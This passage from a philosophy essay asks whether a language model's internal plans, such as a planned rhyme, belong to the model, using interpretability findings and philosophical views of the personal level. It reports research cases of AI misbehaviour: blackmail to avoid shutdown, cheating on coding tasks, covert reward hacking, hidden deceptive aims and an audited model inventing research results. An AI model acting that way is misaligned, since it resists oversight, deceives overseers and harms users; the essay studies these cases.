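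The researchers also told both models not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the readings anyway. Words for failure appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%, respectively. This looks like the Assistant noticing its own lapse, but Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about that interpretation because the instruction might have prompted the words.

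### Does access require a self?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a system could have access, meaning information available for report and reasoning, without anything like a self. The base model's J-space doesn't seem to favor any particular point of view, and the Assistant's point of view comes later. People sometimes describe experiences with no sense of self after taking psychedelic drugs or during meditation, but these states are brief and researchers know about them only from what people say afterwards. A base model would be a lasting example that researchers can examine directly.

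Dehaene and Naccache find the same result striking. In their commentary, they say the base model has information available throughout the system but doesn't seem to monitor itself. They also doubt that even the post-trained Claude has a sense of being the same self over time, since it has no body and conversations don't change its long-term connections.

If they are right, a reportable state might not need an owner, and post-training might only supply a speaker who says "I". But the base model may still have a point of view, even if not a settled one. When it writes a story about two rivals, it may take up one rival's point of view and then the other's, and each plan could belong to the character it is then writing. The researchers also looked for reactions typical of the Assistant, such as sympathy and concern about safety, so they could have missed a point of view unlike the Assistant's.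 They acknowledge that a base model might have a "self" of its own and that it is hard to say how this would show up in the J-space.

Something can also be a subject without having a sense of self. Someone who loses her sense of self under a drug is still the person who had the experience and describes it the next day. And if a rat can plan a route, it doesn't have to think of the plan as its own.

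Reporting a plan takes more than this, because the criterion requires an attitude report. To say "I'm going to write 'fight'", a speaker has to distinguish what it is going to do from what someone else is. A system without any point of view might be able to answer "fight" when asked for the planned word, but not say whose plan it was. Gemma's reports of injected thoughts were most reliable when it answered as the Assistant, which suggests that post-training may help a model make this distinction.

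### A villain's rhyme and a villain's lie

Suppose a user asks for a scene in verse, and the model plays a smuggler called Vane. Soldiers are watching both the town gate and the strait, and Vane wants them to catch a traveller. His first line is "You're wise, my friend, to travel late". The model already has a planning state for "gate", which will lead it to write "The safest road is through the gate."

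Researchers stop the scene after the first line. In one copy of the conversation, an accomplice in the story asks Vane where he will send the traveller. In another, the user steps out of the story and asks the Assistant what comes next. The researchers then repeat both conversations with the planned "gate" swapped for "strait".

If the lie is Vane's plan, he should be able to tell the accomplice, "I'll send him to the gate", and use the plan to work out where to wait with the horses. After the swap, he should say "the strait" instead. But Vane has no plan to rhyme unless the story makes him a poet, just as Hamlet doesn't know that he speaks in verse.

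The Assistant should be able to report the rhyme as its own and say that Vane is about to lie, without saying that it means to deceive anyone. If it knows Vane's plan only from the text, as a reader would, the swap should change Vane's answer but not the Assistant's. If it plays Vane, as Callum plays the bard, the swap should change both answers. The lie would then be part of the Assistant's plan for the scene, and nobody would really intend to deceive the traveller.

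If the plan is the network's, the swap should change both answers in the same way, and either speaker could in principle report the rhyme as well as the lie. Whether the speaker said "I" or "he" would depend only on whose lines the network was producing.

If the plan belongs to no one, the swap could still change both answers, so it wouldn't distinguish this view from the last one. A better test is whether anything in the network represents whose plan it is. If nothing does, we would expect the attribution to follow the wording of the question. Asked "Why are *you* going to deceive him?", the Assistant would accept the lie as its own as readily as it would attribute it to Vane if the question were worded differently.

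The answers would need careful interpretation. Vane might lie to his accomplice too, but his false answer could still depend on his plan. The Assistant might also fail to report the plan simply because Vane was no longer speaking. Gurnee and colleagues mention work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who found that models represent facts about someone in one form while discussing that person and in another form afterwards, and that the models could answer explicit questions only from the first form.

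Results in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggest what might happen. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was a large language model while it was playing an engineer. It replied that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When they steered its activations away from those typical of the Assistant, it said it was not a language model. So, at least in this model, the Assistant can still answer while playing a role, and steering can stop it from doing so.

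Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 roles with a hidden deceptive aim, such as a medical consultant who was to promote traditional remedies over proven ones. They scored its replies from 0 (refusing and telling the user about the aim) to 1 (promoting the aim). The average fell from 0.38 to 0.05 after they trained the model to reflect on ethical principles when asked. The same network can therefore go along with a role's deception or expose it as the Assistant. But the aim was written in the prompt, so exposing it didn't require access to an unspoken plan.

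They also studied a model whose training had led it to cheat on coding tasks. When they began its reply to an ordinary coding request with "I", the readings included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Such words were more common at "I" than over the first 20 tokens of replies the model wrote itself. The researchers suggest that the tendency to deceive may be tied to the model's identity. The conversation has no villain, so it would be natural to attribute any deception to the Assistant.

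For Vane's lie, the "fictional" state might mark the plan as someone else's. There is some evidence that such states affect what a model does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, it said in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fictional", "fake" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

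Researchers could remove the same directions while the model plays Vane, then ask the Assistant whether it means to deceive anyone. If the Assistant now said yes, the "fictional" state would be part of what separates its plans from Vane's. If it still attributed the lie to Vane, it might be relying on another state, or only on the written instruction to play him.

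## Does reportability draw the line in the right place?

The tests with Vane rest on the assumption that a plan belongs to whoever can report it and reason with it. This criterion might wrongly exclude plans that plainly belong to someone, such as those of animals and infants. It might also lead us to wrongly attribute states of its own to a model because it has learned to talk about itself convincingly.

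### Planners who cannot speak

A child who can't talk yet drags a stool across the kitchen and climbs onto it to reach the biscuits. She planned this, although she couldn't have told anyone. The criterion allows for this because it doesn't require every personal-level state to be reportable, but that is a weak defence. The plan is already hers before she learns to talk, so something other than speech must make it hers.

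A better reply is to require only that a subject can reason with its plan, whether or not it can put the plan into words. The child fetches a box if the stool is missing, and waits for her father to leave if he is in the room. She combines her plan with other things she knows, much as Wright's imagined rat could use its belief about the food against a rival. On this version, reporting a plan is one of the things a subject can do with it, and the easiest to test in a subject that talks.

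Some philosophers would hesitate to call a rat's plan "personal". Hornsby thinks that if we don't explain animals' behavior by their intentions and beliefs, distinguishing an animal from its parts would serve a different purpose from distinguishing a person from her parts. Tyler Burge, as Rupert notes in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, prefers to speak of an "individual" level, which fits rats and infants better.

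Few verdicts about language models change if we require only reasoning, not report. Haiku's table of last digits and the count that guides Claude's line breaks each seem to be used for only one task, so they fail this version of the criterion too. Nobody has tested whether a model can use a planned rhyme for anything besides shaping its line. It still makes sense to ask models for reports. A model can talk about almost anything, so if it used a state in many different tasks but could never mention it, we would want to know why.

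Words also leave out some of what people have in mind. A dancer may plan a turn that she could show us but not describe. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues note that the human workspace includes images and intended movements, whereas the states they found in Claude all correspond to words. They suggest this may be because a language model can act only by producing tokens, and they predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. A drawing by such a model should count as a report.

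### Intentions that people don't admit to

A manager schedules every meeting for the one afternoon when a certain colleague is away. She sincerely denies that she is avoiding him, but nothing else explains the pattern. According to Drayson, such explanations, familiar from psychoanalysis, are arguably personal. We explain what the manager did by what she wanted, as we would if she had admitted it, rather than by how some part of her works.

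As with the man who repressed his belief about his father, the criterion can allow for her intention only if some obstacle, perhaps shame, keeps her from reporting it. With a language model, researchers can sometimes find and remove the obstacle, as they did with Gemma's learned refusals.

Habits raise a different problem. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space. For example, a model might have flattered users so often in training that it now does so without forming any state it could report. It would fail the criterion, but this would show only that it didn't plan to flatter anyone. The flattery could still be the model's own habit, just as a woman who says "sorry" whenever someone bumps into her has a habit of her own, even though she doesn't plan to apologise.

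A subject can also state an intention that doesn't control what it does. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote that it would answer 48, corrected this to 24, and then answered 48. Similarly, someone who keeps calling her new partner by an old partner's name still means to say the new one. If the model's correction came from a state that was making it more likely to answer 24, that state could meet the criterion even though it didn't determine the final answer. But the model may only have been repeating a conclusion it had already written down.

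### Learning about yourself from the outside

In 2025, Anthropic published its account of how Haiku adds. A later model could learn that account in training, repeat it to users as a description of itself, and happen to be right. Its belief about its own arithmetic could then meet the criterion, but clause 2 would still exclude the steps of the addition, just as it excludes the linguist's stored rule.

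A model that gets information about itself by reading its own output is harder to exclude. Suppose Claude plans to end a line with "fight" and has written "Prepared to face the coming". Asked for the last word, it rereads the line and guesses "fight". If it had planned "light", it would have written "morning" instead of "coming", and it might then have guessed "light". The plan caused the report, and a different plan would have led to a different report. This satisfies clause 2 as worded, although the model has no more information about its plan than any other reader.

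The best remedy is to add Lindsey's requirement that a state's influence on the report not pass through text the model has already written. A written plan can still be the model's own. If a shopper has forgotten what she meant to cook and someone asks her, she may work it out from her list. The plan was certainly hers when she wrote the list, but her answer doesn't show that she still had it in mind before she looked.

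Even a report that meets this stricter condition may be trivial. A laptop displays its battery level, and the number changes with the battery. The level also determines when the laptop dims its screen and shuts down. But its engineers built in each of those uses, and the laptop can't use the level for anything else. By contrast, the same swap from France to China changed Claude's answers about a capital, a language and a continent. Clause 3 distinguishes the two cases, although it doesn't specify how many uses are enough.

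### Aware of a test but silent about it

Requiring a plan to be reportable leaves open how to treat states that a model could report but doesn't. The best example comes from the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of this test 30 times each. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens readings included "leverage" while the model read about the affair and "survival" while it read about the shutdown. The readings from early in the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional".

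Removing the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "simulation", cut the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 71% to 3%. It also led the model to attempt blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

In the other 29% of the original runs, the model didn't mention a test. All runs of one version begin with the same text, so the model forms the same states when it reads that text. If it mentions the test in only some of those runs, this is because the program picks tokens partly at random. It would be strange to say that the awareness belongs to the model when chance leads it to mention the test, but only to a part of the model when it doesn't.

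We don't treat people that way. A job applicant might stay calm because she suspects that her interviewer is being rude on purpose to see how she reacts. Her suspicion explains her calm whether or not she mentions it, and clause 1 requires only that she *can* report it.

The change in blackmail attempts is more informative than the fall in mentions. A J-lens direction is by definition one that disposes the model to say a word, so removing one should reduce mentions. Nothing in the definition of the "fictional" direction concerns blackmail, so the change in attempts suggests that the model had been using the information to decide what to do, although removing so many directions could also have disturbed its judgement in some other way. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test can't have been its only reason for behaving well.

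None of this shows that the state meets the whole criterion. To find out, researchers would need to ask the model whether it thought the emails were real, in runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. Its answer should change when they change the state. The answer should also distinguish a belief that the emails are fake from a passing suspicion, which a list of words like "fake" and "fictional" can't do.

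The state does seem to track how artificial a prompt looks. The researchers scored how strongly Opus 4.6's readings favoured "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote the prompts in eleven sets of evaluations to look more like real use, the average score fell in all eleven, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

A model can also make a judgement that shapes its reply without reporting it. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The readings over these results included "injection" and "fraud", so the model seems to have recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In its reply, it ignored the results and described made-up research progress instead.

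Even a model's denial that it has an aim doesn't prove that it lacks access to that aim. Researchers trained another model to exploit the biases of the systems that grade AI replies, and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings at the start of its replies, even when a user only asked for 17 times 23, but never appeared in the readings of a comparison model without the hidden aim. If the first model denied having the aim, it might be lying, which would require access to the aim. To find out, researchers would have to remove its reason for concealment and ask again.

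The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so unspoken states may matter more in future.

### Is it explanations that are personal?

The reportability criterion classifies states, but Drayson thinks we should classify explanations instead. She distinguishes horizontal explanations, which cite earlier events, from vertical explanations, which cite a thing's parts. Saying that someone threw a stone is a horizontal explanation of why a window broke, while describing the structure of the glass is a vertical explanation of why it broke into long shards. A personal explanation is a horizontal one that cites what a person believed or wanted. A subpersonal explanation is a vertical one that divides a person's abilities among simpler parts.

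A planned rhyme can appear in both personal and subpersonal explanations. We can explain why Claude wrote "coming" by saying that it was going to end the line with "fight". To explain how Claude can write couplets at all, we describe components that represent sounds, retrieve possible rhymes and favour words that lead up to them. If mental states are computational states, as a common view holds, the two explanations mention the same state, and it makes no sense to ask whether that state is personal or subpersonal. Drayson would say that the reportability criterion draws a version of Stich's distinction under another name.

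Dänzer accepts much of this in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), but objects that some clearly subpersonal explanations are horizontal. For example, psychologists of language explain how a hearer comes to represent what a speaker said by describing a series of events in specialised systems. The explanation of Haiku's "starving rabbit" has the same form, with features for a sound activating features for "rabbit", which later help to produce "like". On Drayson's definitions, this explanation would be neither personal nor subpersonal.

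Dänzer instead classifies statements by what they are "transparently about", which is what anyone who fully understands a statement can see it is about. A personal-level statement, such as "Paul believes that snow is white", is transparently about a person's mental states or intentional actions. A subpersonal statement, such as "Paul's visual module computes a sketch of his surroundings", is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. The statement about Paul's belief remains personal even if beliefs turn out to be nothing more than internal states with a certain role, because this isn't obvious from the statement itself.

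If we extend "person" to include the Assistant, "Claude plans to write 'fight'" is a personal-level statement. "An activation at the line break makes 'fight' more likely" is subpersonal, and "Claude's plan to write 'fight' is stored at the line break" mixes the two levels. Classifying the statements this way doesn't settle whether Claude has a plan. People can make statements about Pegasus even though Pegasus doesn't exist. Similarly, someone who thinks the Assistant is a fiction can agree that a statement about its plans is personal-level and still think it is false.

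Dänzer intends this neutrality so that people who disagree about the mind can use the same distinction. It also means his account and the reportability criterion needn't compete. He says which statements are about a subject's plans, and the criterion is a proposal about what counts as evidence that such a statement is true.

### Does a plan need a real planner?

Hornsby would ask for more than a true description of an inner state. She holds that personal-level explanation is autonomous, meaning that we can't replace it with facts about a person's parts or derive it from them. Suppose a woman moves her hand because she wants to catch a bus driver's attention. A piece of her brain can't have moved the hand for that reason, because to do so through nerves it would have to know how nerves affect hands, and pieces of brain don't know such things. Only the woman can act for a reason, and the answer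 to how she moves her hand when she wants to may be that she just can.

On this view, if anything is trying to rhyme, it is the poet, not the state that represents "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" helps explain how a system can write couplets, but not why a poet chose a word. The view seems too strict about the timing of a plan, because a fact about a system's parts can be evidence against a personal-level claim without replacing it. If someone claimed that Claude had settled on "fight" before starting the line, and changing every state at the line break made no difference to the rhyme, we would have good reason to doubt the claim.

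Hornsby also distinguishes real attributions from "as if" ones. Her word processor behaved as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it believed nothing. We understand a person through a full range of everyday concepts, which cover her feelings as well as her reasons. An assistant that argues, apologises and explains its choices fits far more of those concepts than a word processor does. But Hornsby would probably say that, unless it also has feelings, it only behaves as if it planned a rhyme, even if it gives a grounded report of the plan.

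### Plans in everyday psychology

Westfall argues in *Constructing Persons* that the line depends on the categories people use to understand one another. The visual system, for example, works on the assumption that light comes from above, which allows it to distinguish bumps from dents. A woman may believe the same thing about light, but her visual system doesn't rely on that belief, and in some illusions it operates contrary to what she believes. Only the belief is hers, because everyday psychology has a category for beliefs but not for a visual system's assumptions.

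Westfall mainly argues that no single role could mark out everything we attribute to a person, which includes moods, skills and character traits as well as beliefs and pains. A man may be stubborn without being able to say so, and his stubbornness isn't something he reasons from. Reportability would therefore fail as a general account of the personal level. It can still serve as a sufficient test for states with content, such as beliefs and plans, but then it can't explain what plans have in common with moods.

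Westfall explains this with an idea from the philosopher Brian Epstein. A piece of metal is a dime because a mint produced it in a certain way, but being produced that way makes it a dime only because people accept certain rules about money. Similarly, a state might be an intention because of what it does in a mind, while intentions count as personal because everyday psychology includes them. Reportability could then help establish that a state is an intention without explaining why intentions count as personal.

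Everyday psychology allows a poet to have a rhyme in mind before she starts a line. On Westfall's view, Claude's planned rhyme is personal-level if it is a state of that kind and doesn't just resemble one. Everyday psychology doesn't include a running count of characters that a writer never notices.

Awkwardly, the line could move without any change in the model. Westfall accepts that what counts as personal might differ between two cultures with fundamentally different categories for explaining behavior. If people developed new categories for explaining chatbots, an internal state might become personal-level for that reason alone.

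### Should we draw a line at all?

Rupert argues that there is no personal level. In his view, the best explanations of intelligent behavior combine conscious thoughts, beliefs and memories with processes that nobody can introspect, and assigning these causes to different levels doesn't improve the explanations. He accepts that people have beliefs. He points out that gases behave differently from solids, but no one concludes that nature has a gaseous level and a solid level.

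Rupert lists the features that philosophers usually take to mark the personal level, and the possibility of introspective report is only one of them. Another is that we can properly attribute the state to a person. He finds this unhelpful, because with a little effort we can phrase any process as something a person does. For example, it sounds natural to say that Claude keeps count of the characters in a line, but that doesn't settle whether the count belongs to Claude or only to one of its subsystems.

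Claude's work on the Spanish passages fits his view well. A state in the J-space determined which author it named, and something outside the J-space kept its continuation in Spanish, so a good explanation of its behavior needs both. Likewise, a planned rhyme would be one of several causes of a line. It would be useful to ask when the rhyme is planned, what it affects and whether the model can report it, but asking whether it is also "personal" would add nothing.

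But Rupert mainly objects to treating the personal level as a separate domain that philosophers can investigate without experiments. Using the reportability criterion doesn't require this, since only experiments can show whether a state meets it. Someone who agreed with Rupert could still use the criterion to pick out states that a model can both report and reason with, but they would have to give up the claim that such states belong to a separate level.

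### Four cases

The table applies each view to Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59, the sum it reached, the count that guides Claude's line breaks, and a planned rhyme such as "fight". The five rival views were developed for human minds, so the table's verdicts on language models are extensions of them. "Use in reasoning" is the looser version of the criterion that would include the child with the stool.

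| Criterion | Addition method | Sum | Line-break count | Planned rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportability | Not met; the model described other steps | Probably met | Not met, as far as anyone has shown | Untested |
| Use in reasoning | Not met, as far as anyone has shown | Probably met | Not met, as far as anyone has shown | Untested beyond the line itself |
| Hornsby | The work of parts | The Assistant's only if it is a real agent | The work of a part | The Assistant's only if it is a real agent |
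| Drayson | Helps explain how the model can add | Can appear in either kind of explanation | Helps explain how the model can break lines | Can appear in either kind of explanation |
| Dänzer | Claims about the two pathways are subpersonal | "Haiku thinks the answer is 95" is personal | Claims about the internal count are subpersonal | "Claude plans to write 'fight'" is personal; claims about the activation are subpersonal |
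| Westfall | Not personal; no everyday category fits | Personal if it is a belief | Not personal; no everyday category fits | Personal if it is an intention |
| Rupert | A cause of the answer, at no special level | A cause of later answers, at no special level | A cause of the line breaks, at no special level | A cause of the line, at no special level |
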